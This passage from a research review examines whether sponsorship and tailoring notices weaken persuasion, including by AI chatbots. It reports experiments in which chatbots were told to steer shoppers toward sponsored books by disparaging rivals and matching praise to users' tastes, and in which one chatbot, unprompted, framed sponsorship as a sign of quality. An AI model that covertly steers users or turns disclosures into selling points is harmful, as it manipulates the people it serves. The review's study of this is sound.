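Boerman and van Reijmersdal offer a plausible explanation. In that experiment the label named the advertiser ("contained advertising by Alive Shoes"), so viewers knew what to watch for. In the study where late labels worked better, the label was a vaguer notice about paid product placement. A viewer who gets a vague notice at the start has to stay on guard for the whole program, and will probably forget. If she gets it at the end, she can think back and work out which part it refers to. By the same reasoning,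 "This assistant may tailor its answers" at the top of a long chat is about the least useful combination of wording and timing.

Vague notices can also make a writer less credible. In an experiment on blogs, readers found the blogger most credible when the blog explicitly disclosed that a company had paid for the review, and least credible when it disclosed only that it accepted sponsors, who might influence its content. The general disclosure gave readers a reason to distrust the blogger without identifying which posts sponsors had influenced.

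How long a label stays visible may affect judgment more than recognition. Viewers recognized the advertising equally well whether they saw a label for three seconds or six, but only the six-second label made them think less of the brand. Perhaps it takes longer to reconsider a message than to classify it. A small notice that users can dismiss at a glance might therefore help them recognize what it discloses without affecting their opinions.

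### Who responds, and for how long

Labels helped adults recognize advertising (a correlation of 0.300) but had almost no effect on recognition among children and adolescents (0.019). Brand attitudes also worsened only among adults. Whether the content was online or offline made no detectable difference, which is mildly encouraging for applying these results to a newer medium.

The effect on brand attitude weakened over time. Each later year of data collection moved the correlation by 0.044 in the positive direction, a large shift relative to the average of −0.108. The effects on recognition and understanding did not detectably change. Wojdynski, in the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*, had wondered how recognition would change as the novelty of native ads wore off. These figures suggest that labels kept informing people,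 but that people came to mind less about what they learned. People might similarly react strongly to a tailoring notice in its first month and then mostly stop reacting to it.

Eisend and colleagues ran nearly 100 of these comparisons, testing each characteristic separately, so about five would look significant by chance even if none of the characteristics mattered. The differences for timing, wording and age are more believable than most because they are large and there were reasons to expect them.

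### Adding a warning in advance

If readers are too busy to think about a label, a warning beforehand might prepare them. An experiment with 156 students in Austria tested this with two notices, shown alone, together or not at all. The students looked at a news page with an article praising an invented sportswear brand. Half saw the label "Paid advertisement" above the headline. Half saw a pop-up before the page, asking them to think about who was behind each article and cautioning that some came from sources that were not independent.

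About 82% of the students shown the label did not recognize it. The pop-up made students more skeptical of the article. The label did not detectably increase skepticism on its own, but it added to skepticism when it followed the pop-up. Students who scored higher on a questionnaire about understanding online media responded more strongly to both notices. More skeptical students also tended to be more irritated at being told what to think about the brand.

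The idea is sensible, but this study is weak evidence for it. Each group had only about 40 communication students, most of them women. One of the published statistics is also wrong as printed. For a check on whether the label was noticed, the paper gives a chi-square of 2.41 and a P value of 0.01, but that chi-square corresponds to a P value of about 0.12. The experiment also measured suspicion of an article about a fictional brand, so it can't show that suspicious readers would buy anything different.

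Amazeen and Muddiman provide some support from another experiment in *Saving Media or Trading on Trust*. Readers again had trouble recognizing labeled native ads, and an inoculation message, which prepares people for a persuasive tactic before they meet it, made recognition more likely. Attitudes toward the publisher and its perceived credibility declined, more so for online publishers than for established ones. Readers' better understanding therefore hurts the publisher, which has little reason to volunteer a clear warning.

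### Labels on a chatbot's recommendations

All of these labels accompanied fixed content. Unlike an article, a chatbot can detect a reader's hesitation over the word "sponsored" and give her a reason to ignore the label.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested labels in this setting with 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read eBooks. Participants chose one book from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles and expected to receive it. One in five of the books they saw was randomly designated "sponsored", so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

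Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five AI models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one version, the chatbot put the sponsored book first and described every book neutrally. In three others, it had instructions to steer people toward the sponsored book. One of these gave no notice, one included labels and a warning, and one tried to hide the steering.

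| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuading, no notice | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuading, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuading covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column is an average score that counts people who noticed no bias as zero. The five models did not differ detectably in how persuasive they were.

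Participants chose sponsored books about as often with a neutral chatbot as with a search page. Instructing the chatbot to persuade them more than doubled the share who chose a sponsored book. In the labeled version, more than half still chose one, even though they knew from the start that the chatbot would promote some products and saw the word "Sponsored" beside each of those products.

This is stronger evidence on behavior than nearly everything in the older literature, because people chose something they thought they would get. But the stakes were low. When participants could swap their book for $1, between 61% and 70% took the dollar, although the average book in the catalog cost $7.40. People who care that little about which book they get have little reason to act on a label. Someone choosing a loan might give the label more attention, or might rely even more on the assistant because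 the decision is difficult.

### Does a drop of 5.7 points count as no effect?

Salvi and colleagues correctly report that the labels did not significantly reduce persuasion, but the experiment does not support the conclusion that labels don't work.

The share of people choosing sponsored books fell from 61.2% to 55.5% when labels and a warning were shown. The 95% interval for this difference, calculated from the published standard errors of 2.4 and 2.5 points, runs from a drop of 12.6 points to a rise of 1.1 (the standard error of the difference is √(2.4² + 2.5²), or about 3.5 points). The labels and warning may therefore have had no effect, or may have stopped as many as one person in eight from choosing a sponsored book.

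The paper's headline P value of 0.47 makes the evidence that labels reduce persuasion look weaker than it is. That value is corrected for ten comparisons between the five conditions, and without the correction it is 0.10. The researchers had also predicted that labels would reduce persuasion, and a one-sided test of that prediction alone would give about 0.05. The correction is a reasonable way to avoid false alarms, but the confidence interval is a better guide to how much labels help.

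The result would also fail an equivalence test with a margin as wide as 10 points. The 90% interval runs from a drop of about 11.5 points to roughly zero, so the experiment can't rule out a benefit of that size. Salvi and colleagues planned for about 400 people in each condition, enough to detect a difference of around 10 points. They would have needed about 1,170 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 61.2% to 55.5%.

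Active persuasion raised the rate at which people chose sponsored books from 26.8% with the neutral chatbot to 61.2%, a gain of 34.4 points. By an adapted version of the earlier formula, the notice removed 5.7 of those points, or about 17% of the gain. If the gain is treated as exact, the interval for that share runs from −3% to 37%. Even at the upper end, well over half of the chatbot's added influence remained despite the label and warning together.

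Participants were also not randomly assigned to the labeled or unlabeled persuading chatbot. The first study, which ran from January 19 to 26, 2026, used the unlabeled chatbot, and the second, which ran from February 9 to 11, used the labeled one. The 5.7-point gap is therefore between two groups of people recruited about two weeks apart.

Both studies used the same recruitment site, screening and task, so a large distortion seems unlikely. But the gap is small enough that a modest difference between the batches of participants could erase or double it, and the interval does not account for this. The second study randomized people between the labeled chatbot and the covert one, and the labeled chatbot's sales rate for sponsored books was 14.8 points higher. This result is weak evidence about the effect of labels, because the covert chatbot was also instructed to be subtle and promoted the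 books less forcefully.

### What the labels missed

The chatbot's tactics suggest why a label might do so little. Salvi and colleagues classified the tactics in every conversation. With no notice, the chatbot connected the sponsored book to the user's stated tastes 65 percentage points more often than it did the other books. It also attached caveats and warnings to the other books 55 points more often than to the sponsored one, and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often.

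The two tactics that disparaged competing books were the strongest predictors of whether someone chose the sponsored book, followed by appeals to personal taste. This does not prove that the tactics caused the choices, because the chatbot picked them as each conversation developed. Still, a "Sponsored" label beside one book gives a reader no reason to doubt what the chatbot has told her about the other four. The label also doesn't reveal that the chatbot was reserving the line "perfect for someone who loves slow-burning mysteries" for whichever book had a sponsor.

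The chatbot with labels used almost exactly the same tactics, but it also sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality or relevance. Nobody had told it to do this, but its instructions were to disclose the sponsorship and persuade people strongly, and using the disclosure as a selling point does both.

The 35.1% detection figure is based on a question about bias, not about the labels. The survey asked, "Did you notice any bias in the [AI shopping assistant / search interface] recommendations?" In the labeled group, 39.9% said yes, compared with 22.3% in the group with no notice. Those who said yes then picked out the promoted books with 87.3% accuracy. But a person could see every label, conclude that the recommendations were fair, and truthfully answer no. Salvi and colleagues suspect that many did something like this, registering that a book was sponsored without connecting it to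 the chatbot's advice. A question about the labels would have shown whether people missed them or saw them and carried on.

People have less to notice when ads are unlabeled. Tang and Shin (2026) warn in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* that chatbots can covertly influence purchases through personalized advertising. Many of their participants reported that the AI had influenced their decisions. These reports suggest that people can recognize influence afterward, but they are a poor measure of its size because some people may have been influenced without realizing it.

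### After the full explanation

At the end of the book experiment, the researchers told everyone what the study was about and which books had been sponsored. Participants then chose again between keeping their book and taking the dollar. Among those who had used the search page, the share who kept the book hardly changed. Among those who had used the persuading chatbot, it fell by 5.2 percentage points if they had seen no notice and by 5.0 points if they had seen labels and a warning.

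The second figure is surprising because people in the labeled group had already learned that the chatbot would promote certain books, and had seen which ones. If the labels had told them everything they needed to know, the explanation should have changed fewer minds than it did in the unlabeled group. Salvi and colleagues infer that the explanation was more informative than the labels because it presented the conversation as an attempt at manipulation. That fits the path model, in which knowing that something is an ad matters less than understanding its purpose. Alternatively, participants who had just read about manipulation may have felt they ought to object to it.

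Few people in the labeled group changed their choice. Of the 400, about 155 had first kept their book, and about 85% of those still kept it, while 23 took the dollar instead. Three people switched the other way. Keeping the book may have been a sound decision, since the sponsored books were as good as the others. People could choose only between the book and a dollar, so the result doesn't show how many would have picked a different book.

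## Does telling people that a message was tailored to them weaken it?

The "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment did not disclose that the chatbot was tailoring its praise to shoppers' tastes. Carrella and colleagues ran the most direct test of a notice that discloses tailoring, using political ads.

### A warning over ads that match the reader's personality

The ads came from a pool of 1,552 that had appeared on Facebook in the UK between December 2019 and December 2021. A language model estimated from each ad's text whether it would appeal more to people high or low in openness to experience. The researchers recruited people from the top and bottom 30% of openness scores so that it was clear which ads suited whom. Each participant rated 15 ads without pictures or the advertiser's name. Five did not match the participant's personality, five did, and five matched but had a warning popup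 on top.

Everyone rated all three kinds of ad, so the researchers could compare ratings from the same person. Their pilot study, with 565 people, had compared separate groups. It found a drop in persuasiveness that was not statistically significant, but it had only about a 25% chance of detecting a reduction of the size they were looking for.

The popup stayed on screen until participants clicked to close it, so they were unlikely to overlook it the way readers overlook sponsorship labels. In the second and third studies, it began, "This advertisement appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you", and gave psychological microtargeting as the likely reason. The popup in the first study also explained what microtargeting is and why it can be dangerous. For the later studies, the researchers moved this explanation into the instructions and added a comprehension question. Participants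 who answered it wrongly saw the instructions again.

Most participants therefore probably noticed and understood the warning. The studies test whether such readers find the ad less persuasive. The table gives changes in ratings on a five-point scale, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Study | Participants | Effect of adding the popup | Effect of a poor match | Share of the advantage removed | Equivalence margin as a share of the advantage |
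|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 666 | −0.026 (−0.097 to 0.044) | −0.215 (−0.369 to −0.061) | 12% | 59% |
| Second | 432 | −0.033 (−0.106 to 0.039) | −0.149 (−0.287 to −0.011) | 22% | 85% |
| Third | 669 | −0.063 (−0.126 to −0.001) | −0.171 (−0.328 to −0.014) | 37% | 74% |

The last two columns come from applying the earlier formula to the published estimates, with the mismatched ads standing in for an untailored version. Carrella and colleagues did not calculate these values.

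The paper's title states that warnings fail to eliminate the advantage of microtargeting, and the data support that. In all three studies, people rated matched ads higher than unmatched ads, even when the matched ads carried a popup warning. The paper's stronger conclusion, that the popup has practically no effect, depends on an equivalence margin (the largest effect counted as practically zero) that was more than half of microtargeting's advantage in every study.

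The power calculations have the same weakness. Carrella and colleagues report that the three studies had at least a 94% chance of detecting a 5% fall in persuasiveness. Matched ads without a popup scored about 2.7 to 2.8, so a 5% fall is about 0.14 points, or 63% of the matched ads' advantage in the first study, 92% in the second and 83% in the third. The studies were therefore very likely to detect the effect of a warning that removed that much of the advantage, but much less likely to detect the effect of one that removed a quarter of it.

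Pooling the studies, weighted by precision, gives a better estimate. The popup lowered ratings by 0.043 points (95% interval 0.004 to 0.082) and matching raised them by 0.176 (0.090 to 0.262), so the popup removed about 24% of the advantage from matching. Both effects are uncertain, so the interval for that share is wide, from roughly 2% to 60%. It should probably be wider still, because the calculation treats the studies as independent, but the first two recruited from the same pools of earlier participants.

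The warning probably weakened the matched ads a little. The best estimate is that it removed about a quarter of their advantage, but the data are also consistent with it removing half, or almost none.

### Why the true share could be higher or lower

The mismatched ads were written for people at the other end of the openness scale, so the 0.176-point gap includes any harm from the bad fit. If that harm made up half the gap, the advantage from tailoring would be 0.088 points, and the popup's 0.043 points would be about half of that advantage. Nobody has measured this split in these studies, so 24% could considerably underestimate the protection.

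The instructions may also have weakened the comparison. Carrella and colleagues told participants that the popup would appear on some of the targeted ads but not all. Participants who believed this had reason to be wary of every ad. If they were, the popup's estimated effect is only what a specific warning adds to a general one, and a reader who had never heard of microtargeting might react more strongly to the popup.

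The study may also overstate how much the warnings weaken the ads. People who see a series of ads, some with warnings and some without, can guess what the researchers expect and may lower their ratings to please them. Showing the warnings to only one of two separate groups would have made the purpose less obvious, but the pilot study shows that this design needs many more people.

The source of the data may matter too. Participants had answered the personality questionnaire themselves, through the same recruitment site, and were told this in the instructions. Carrella and colleagues cite research in which people were less willing to accept targeting when a company had tracked them across websites or inferred facts from their behavior. Their popup therefore disclosed a relatively innocent use of data.

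An AI assistant's notice might reveal something less expected, such as a memory that the user never asked it to keep. That could provoke a stronger reaction, but perhaps not a useful one. A user annoyed that an assistant remembered her debts has learned something about privacy, but she still doesn't know how much they influenced the wording of its advice.

All of these results are ratings of persuasiveness. The researchers did not ask whether anyone's opinion of a policy or party had changed. The researchers suggest that a popup might make people less likely to click on or share an ad even if they still find it persuasive. This is possible, but the rating scale already included an item about clicking on the ad's link.

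Carrella and colleagues offer two explanations for why the popup did so little. One comes from research showing that false information continues to influence people's reasoning even after they accept a correction. Advance warnings reduce this influence but don't eliminate it. If people find it hard to disregard a claim they know to be false, they should find it at least as hard to disregard a style that suits them, since a tailored ad may contain no false statement to reject.

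The other explanation is that people don't mind personalization. Surveys show that people object more to the collection of personal data than to the personalized services that depend on it. Some participants may even have taken the popup as confirmation that the ad suited them, which would have made it partly a recommendation.

If people try to discount a tailored message and fail, a notice might work better if it showed them the untailored version. If they see no reason to discount it, the notice would have to give them a reason for concern. The ratings don't show which explanation is right, because a reader who tried and failed would give much the same rating as one who never tried.

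### Ads disclosed as written for a type of person

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, tested a milder disclosure. They asked GPT-3 to write pairs of iPhone ads for people at opposite ends of a personality trait. For extraversion, one ad was for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and the other for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants compared the two ads in each pair on 11-point scales, then took a personality test.

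The experiment on disclosure had 471 participants in three groups. The researchers told the first group nothing about where the ads came from. They told the second that GPT-3, an AI program, had written the ads. They told the third this too, and added that they had asked for ads tailored to different personalities. Many studies of disclosure lack a comparison group like the first, which received no disclosure.

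Across the whole sample, people preferred ads written for their own level of extraversion, conscientiousness and openness. For each additional standard deviation of extraversion, participants' preference for the extraverted ad was 0.29 standard deviations stronger. The figures for conscientiousness and openness were 0.20 and 0.16, and agreeableness had no effect. None of these relationships differed significantly between the groups, and Matz and colleagues conclude that the effects largely persisted despite the disclosures.

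That wording is fair, but the experiment was too small to show that disclosure makes no difference. If the groups were of equal size, the published intervals imply that the experiment had only about a 60% chance of detecting a disclosure that completely removed an extraversion effect of 0.29, and about a 27% chance for an openness effect of 0.16. It would usually have missed a disclosure that halved either effect. The paper reports no equivalence test for these comparisons, and one with a useful margin would not have shown equivalence.

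Another problem is that participants compared two ads with each other, so if the disclosure made them equally skeptical of both, their ratings would not show it. The experiment could detect a disclosure that weakened the matched ad in particular, but not one that made people think less of iPhone ads in general.

The disclosure also told participants how the ads were made, not that any ad had been tailored to them personally. Everyone saw both ads in each pair, and nobody had chosen either ad for a particular participant. An outgoing person who learned that some ads were written for outgoing people had no reason to feel personally targeted, and she might reasonably have looked for the ad meant for people like her.

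This experiment therefore adds little to the estimate from Carrella and colleagues. It does show that people can know an AI system wrote ads for different personalities and still prefer the ads written for their own. Knowing this does not reliably make tailored messages unattractive, but how much it weakens them is still unknown.

### Notices on political ads in a feed

The popup by Carrella and colleagues blocked the ad until the reader closed it. Social media companies usually put a line of small text on the post instead, and many users never take it in. Dobber, Kruikemeier and colleagues (2021) tested labels on online political ads in *Effectiveness of Online Political Ad Disclosure Labels* and concluded that they "may be less effective than regulators imagine". They advised lawmakers not to rely mainly on labels for transparency.

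*To see, or not to see?* (Jansen, 2024) reports four experiments showing that a notice's design matters a great deal. In the first, 227 German Facebook users gave their views on climate regulation and then saw a political post that agreed with them. The post carried either no notice, Facebook's usual line about who had paid for it, or a more prominent notice that the content "has been targeted at you based on your online behavior". Most participants did not recall the disclosure. The notices had no detectable effect on persuasion knowledge, on the credibility of the post and its source, or on trust.

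Jansen also ran a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit the hypotheses of an effect and of no effect. It favored no effect, which is better evidence than a nonsignificant result alone. This matters to a regulator who wants to know what happens when platforms add such a notice. But most participants apparently did not read the notice, so the result is weak evidence about people who do.

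The second experiment, with 547 Facebook users, made the notice interactive. The notice listed, in red, underlined words, age, gender and online behavior as the basis for the targeting. Moving the cursor over a word opened a box with details, including the participant's own age group or gender. Participants opened a box less than once on average. Only 17% of those shown this notice later recalled it correctly, compared with 70% of those shown Facebook's familiar sponsorship line.

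Jansen suggests that people recall a familiar label more easily. Guessing may also explain some of the gap. A Facebook user who noticed neither label but had to say which one she had seen would probably name the one she sees every day. If so, 70% overestimates how many people noticed the sponsorship line, and the gap between it and the new notice is smaller than it appears.

For their third experiment, Jansen and Krämer switched to Instagram and designed a new targeting notice to look like the warnings the platform had put on misinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic. Among the 450 participants, 84% of those who saw the notice recalled it correctly, compared with 32% of those who saw Instagram's ordinary sponsorship label. However, *Balancing perceptions of targeting*, the researchers' full account, reports that participants had to keep the post on screen for at least 15 seconds. Few people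 look at an ad that long in ordinary use, so recall there would probably be lower than 84%.

These figures suggest that most readers can take in a conspicuous tailoring notice if they stay on the page. Someone who asks an AI assistant about her finances may well spend 15 seconds reading the answer, so a notice in a chat is more likely to be taken in than one in a feed.

### What happens when people do notice

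The notice on Instagram increased participants' awareness that the ad was targeted at them. Those who were more aware saw more benefits in targeting, such as getting relevant information, but did not report more concern about privacy. This is evidence against the assumption that awareness of targeting leads to distrust. The experiment did not measure whether the ad persuaded anyone, so it can't show whether awareness made people harder to influence.

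The interactive Facebook notice gives more encouraging, though indirect, evidence for disclosure. People who better recognized the attempt to persuade them argued more with the message in their heads. Those who argued more found its source less credible and viewed the politician less favorably. They did not become noticeably angrier or more annoyed. Persuasion knowledge theory predicts this chain, with reasoning playing a larger role than emotion.

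But the targeting notice did not start that chain. Participants who saw it scored slightly lower on persuasion knowledge than those who saw the sponsorship line, and the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance to interpret. The later links are correlations, and some of the influence may run the other way, since people who dislike a politician are quicker to argue with his ad. The experiment also had no group without a label, so it can't show what either notice does on its own.

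In the fourth experiment, Jansen and van Ooijen used eye tracking to compare two prominent Instagram labels, one about sponsorship and one about targeting. The wording made no meaningful difference to how long people looked at the label. People who looked at a label for longer processed the message more critically and also looked at the ad for longer. Since participants chose how long to look, those who looked longer may already have been more careful readers. If a label does cause people to study an ad, it brings the advertiser more attention as well as more scrutiny.

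Kruikemeier, Sezgin and Boerman (2016), in *Political Microtargeting*, found a similar split among 122 people who saw ads on Facebook. A personalized ad from a political party activated persuasion knowledge only among people who recalled the "Sponsored" label, and this knowledge was associated with less intention to share or comment on the ad. Some participants also saw a text explaining how personalized advertising works, but it did not increase their persuasion knowledge or change their response to the ad. With so few people, the experiment could have missed small or moderate effects, but its result fits the later ones. A general explanation of personalization gives readers little help in resisting a particular ad.

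Notices had more effect in a larger experiment, reported in *Shielding citizens?* (2024), with 1,331 people. The notices were modeled on the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, and the Honest Ads Act, a proposed American law on online political ads. Both notices increased persuasion knowledge, but the paper calls the chance that a notice makes an ad less effective "present but slim". Together with the popup experiments, this suggests that notices raise awareness more reliably than they reduce persuasion. Sponsorship labels showed the same pattern.

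In most of these experiments, people in every group saw an ad that suited them, and only the notice varied. These experiments can't show what share of the tailoring advantage the notice removed, because no group saw an untailored ad.

Binder and colleagues (2022), in *Why am I getting this ad?*, showed 430 participants ads from a party they favored or one they did not. A notice said that the ad was targeted using either demographics and location or the person's preferences. The notice about preferences was more revealing, but it did not make people more suspicious of manipulation or more aware of targeting than the notice about demographics did.

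People who saw ads from a party they favored were more aware of the targeting, yet they perceived less intent to manipulate them and rated the party more favorably. They also said they were less inclined to protect their privacy. Binder and colleagues conclude that people do not activate their defenses when a party they favor targets them.

Persuasion knowledge theory usually links recognizing targeting with being suspicious of it, but here the people who best understood that they had been targeted were less suspicious, because they liked the party targeting them. If the same holds for tailored content, a notice will have the least effect where the tailoring has been most successful. The parallel is only suggestive, because party loyalty is a stronger bond than most people have with a chatbot, and an ad from a favored party differs somewhat from a message rewritten to suit its reader. Still,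 users have usually chosen their assistant, and many value its personalization.

### Recognizing tailoring without a notice

People can also spot tailoring for themselves. In the stock-ranking experiment by Rahman and colleagues, participants rated how much the AI's recommendations seemed tailored to them and drew on information about them. On a seven-point scale, the average was 5.57 among people who got tailored arguments and 3.39 among the others. The tailored group also rated the AI's influence on their decision higher, at 5.20 compared with 4.46.

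Tailored arguments raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, even though people recognized the tailoring. With 120 people in each group, the 95% interval for that 24-point difference is about 12 to 36 points. The AI used the same facts about the companies and the same six-stage sequence of arguments with both groups, so the difference comes from how it related the facts to the person.

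Doubting the advice did not stop participants from moving toward it either. The more a participant's first ranking differed from the AI's, the less correct they judged the AI's ranking, yet the further they moved toward it. This is partly because someone who already agrees with the AI cannot move closer. But participants who disagreed more at first were also more likely to change their ranking, and their stated likelihood of investing shifted further in the AI's favor. Rahman and colleagues argue that a person can be skeptical of advice without resisting it.

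They also present the experiment as further evidence on disclosure, with participants who recognized the personalization themselves instead of reading about it. It is reasonable evidence that awareness is not enough. If noticing the tailoring had led people to discount it completely, the 24-point gap should have disappeared. Participants probably did notice it, since it is hard to miss an AI mentioning your household income while discussing drug companies.

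But the experiment did not test disclosure, because nobody received a notice. Most of the participants who recognized the tailoring had received it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of recognizing it. Separating them would require giving a randomly chosen group the same tailored arguments, along with a notice before the second ranking. Rahman and colleagues asked about tailoring only after people had made their final decision, and the question may have prompted some of them to think about it for the first time.

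The experiment's other form of personalization can't substitute for the missing group. For half of the participants, the AI matched its conversational style to their personality. People recognized this less clearly (5.23 compared with 4.72 on a similar scale), and it had a smaller effect. The share who changed their ranking rose from 40.8% to 53.3%, a difference that was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The more visible form of tailoring was also the more effective, but matching someone's tone and relating an investment to their circumstances are different techniques, so the comparison can't show what visibility contributed.

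A tailoring notice would have told most participants something they had already worked out. An intent disclosure would have given them new information, because they did not know that the researchers had fixed the AI's ranking in advance.

The missing group could change the conclusion considerably, because the experiment's results are consistent with recognition either weakening or strengthening the effect of tailoring. Suppose that 65% of participants would have changed their ranking if the AI had tailored its arguments without anyone recognizing it. Recognition would then have removed (65 − 59.2) / (65 − 35), or about 19%, of the tailoring advantage. If the figure were 55% instead, recognition would have increased the advantage by about 21%, perhaps because people took the personal details as a sign that the advice was relevant to them.

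## Can a disclosure make tailored content more persuasive?

Some notices have made ads more persuasive. This might be because readers take a notice as evidence that the message fits them, or because they reward the sender for being open. A notice might also change how an adviser behaves and how comfortable the listener feels refusing the advice.

### Reading the notice as a description of oneself

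Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, studied ads targeted using people's online behavior. In their first experiment, 188 college students spent 10 minutes online and then all saw the same ad for an invented restaurant serving "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". One group read that the ad was "targeted specifically to you based on your online activity". Another read that the targeting used demographic information such as gender and age, and a third got no explanation.

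The students then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to buy a discount coupon for the restaurant. Marsden, in *Transparent Behavioural Targeting Boosts Ad Effectiveness by 17%*, reports averages of 4.18 with the behavioral notice, 3.56 with no notice and 3.39 with the demographic notice. The last two did not differ significantly.

Students who got the behavioral notice were also more likely to say that the ad implied they had sophisticated tastes in food. Summers and colleagues argue that people treat such an ad as a label. If a company picks a sophisticated restaurant for someone based on what she does online, she may conclude that she is more sophisticated than she thought, and buy accordingly. Age and gender reveal much less about her as an individual. "Just being aware of being targeted is not enough to change how you act," Smith said in Ohio State University's *Targeted online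 ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016).

The other three experiments support this account. Oetting's *How Targeted Ads Change the Way We Think About Ourselves* describes one in which students rated themselves as more sophisticated after seeing a luxury watch ad that they believed was based on their browsing. In another, an ad for an environmentally friendly speaker made people feel "greener" and more inclined to donate to an environmental charity unconnected to the speaker. The last experiment advertised hot chocolate as either an outdoor or an indoor drink. The outdoor ad did not influence people with no interest in the outdoors, and an ad accurately targeted at such people could make them feel even less outdoorsy. The label has to be plausible, and it seems to strengthen tendencies people already have.

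None of these ads was actually targeted, so the restaurant experiment compared an untailored message that carried a notice (V) with the same message without one (U). V scored 0.62 points higher. A company that knew nothing about these students could therefore have gained 0.62 points by claiming to know something about them.

The size of that gain is uncertain. With equal groups and a standard deviation of 1.7 points, which is typical for such scales, the 95% interval would run from about 0.02 to 1.22 points. Marsden also doubts that the notice worked by changing how students saw themselves. He thinks it may have reminded them of things they had recently done, which made related choices come to mind more easily. The notice would help the persuader under either explanation.

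An unflattering label might also make tailored content more persuasive. In *Adding Insult to Algorithm*, Petro (2020) tested personalized ads that draw attention to a person's shortcomings, such as ads for weight loss products. She found "some support" for a temporary shift in how people saw themselves. This evidence is tentative because the study had only 120 participants across five groups.

Outside the laboratory, advertisers mark behaviorally targeted ads with AdChoices, a small blue triangle. Summers and colleagues, writing in The Conversation, suggest that this icon may drive much of the effects they found, but Oetting cites a 2015 report that fewer than one person in ten knew what it meant. A sentence in an assistant's answer would be much easier to understand, so it could have a stronger effect, whether good or bad.

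### Claiming that a message is personal

Health researchers use "placebo tailoring" to test the effect of claiming that content is tailored without actually tailoring it. In one experiment, 240 adult smokers received a standard booklet about quitting, a slightly personalized one or an extensively personalized one. The material about smoking was identical in all three. The more personal the booklet looked, the better smokers rated it, but there was only a trend toward greater readiness to quit.

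Webb (2005), in *Do Expectancies Influence Outcomes for Tailored Smoking Cessation Messages?*, followed this up with 205 smokers. Half received a booklet that looked personalized and half a standard one. Separately, some smokers first got a short message meant to raise their expectations of tailored materials. The personalized look improved smokers' ratings of the content, their readiness to quit, how much they thought about the material, and their progress toward quitting. The message improved the first three, but Webb does not list progress toward quitting among its effects.

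This is good evidence that claiming content is tailored can make people more receptive to it, but weaker evidence that the claim changes what they do. Few people would object if a booklet helped smokers quit by looking more personal than it was, but the same technique would also work for selling cigarettes.

Three other experiments compared messages that were personalized with messages that people only perceived as personalized. Recipients often mistook generic messages for personalized ones, and vice versa, and perceived rather than actual personalization explained their better response. But people may believe a message was written for them because they like it. Field experiments with email ads avoid this problem by recording behavior. Adding the recipient's name to the subject line, which gives no information about the product, raised the open rate from 9.05% to 10.80%. Sales leads rose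 from 0.39% to 0.51%, or about 12 more for every 10,000 emails.

The effect is not reliable, though. *Examining the (In)effectiveness of Personalized Communication* reports an experiment in which 289 people received one of five digital newsletters. One was generic, and one raised readers' expectations that the content was for them. The others identified the reader, placed the content in a context familiar to the reader, or combined all three techniques. None of the personalized newsletters was more persuasive than the generic one. The experiment could have missed a modest effect, since each group had fewer than 60 people, but a related study suggests why there might really be no effect. People paid more attention to ads they perceived as personalized, and the extra attention produced both favorable and unfavorable thoughts. A weak argument may therefore do worse once people believe it was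 meant for them.

### Which uses of data people accept

A notice can also reveal how the sender got its information about the user. Kim, Barasz and John (2019), in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, argue that people judge these methods by the rules they apply to friends. A woman may tell two friends that she is trying to lose weight and still object if one of them tells the other. She may also object if a friend she hasn't told guesses it and says so.

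To find out whether people apply such rules to advertising, Kim and colleagues asked 149 people whether Facebook should show them ads based on each of 30 practices. The answers depended mostly on whether the information came from the site itself or from other websites, and on whether people had stated it or the company had inferred it. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.58 for using activity on the site and 3.05 for using activity on other websites. It was 4.08 for using stated facts and 3.11 for using inferred ones. Even the more acceptable practices therefore scored only slightly above the scale's midpoint of 4.

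Two laboratory experiments then tested notices about these practices. In one, 449 people browsed films and saw an ad for an invented online bookstore. In the other, 348 people filled in a short shopper profile and saw an ad for an online art gallery. The table shows participants' average interest in visiting and buying from the shop, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Ad | No reason given | Acceptable source of data | Unacceptable source of data |
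|---|---|---|---|
| Bookstore | 3.87 | 3.56 (clicks on this site) | 2.83 (clicks on another site) |
| Art gallery | 2.96 | 3.10 (facts the person stated) | 2.52 (facts the company inferred) |

Revealing an unacceptable source clearly reduced interest. The Intercept reported drops of 24% and 17%, and described people in the first case as "less likely to be interested". These percentages measure how far the average rating fell below the average of the other two groups, not how many people lost interest.

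Revealing an acceptable source did not raise interest. For the bookstore, the published figures imply a change of −0.31 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.70 to 0.08. Kim and colleagues had told all three groups, including the one that got no reason, that the ad was targeted. Their notices added only the source of the data, so any benefit from learning that the ad was "for you" was already present in every group. This may explain why the result differs from that of the restaurant experiment, where a notice about online behavior raised purchase interest by 0.62.

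The participants also differed. Those in the bookstore experiment were 36 on average, and Summers and colleagues say that younger people, including most of their students, like targeted ads. Such attitudes affect how people respond to disclosure. In *Raise the Curtains*, Samat, Acquisti and Babcock found that a targeting notice made people who disliked targeted advertising think less of the product and made them less likely to buy it.

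Kim and colleagues attribute the drop in interest to privacy concerns outweighing the appeal of personalization. The ratings fit that explanation, but the printed results of the formal test are doubtful because the paper gives exactly the same estimate and standard error for this indirect effect in three different studies, which suggests a copying error. The researchers also asked about privacy after participants had seen the notice and rated the ad, so some may have been justifying their earlier reaction.

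### Disclosure on a trusted site

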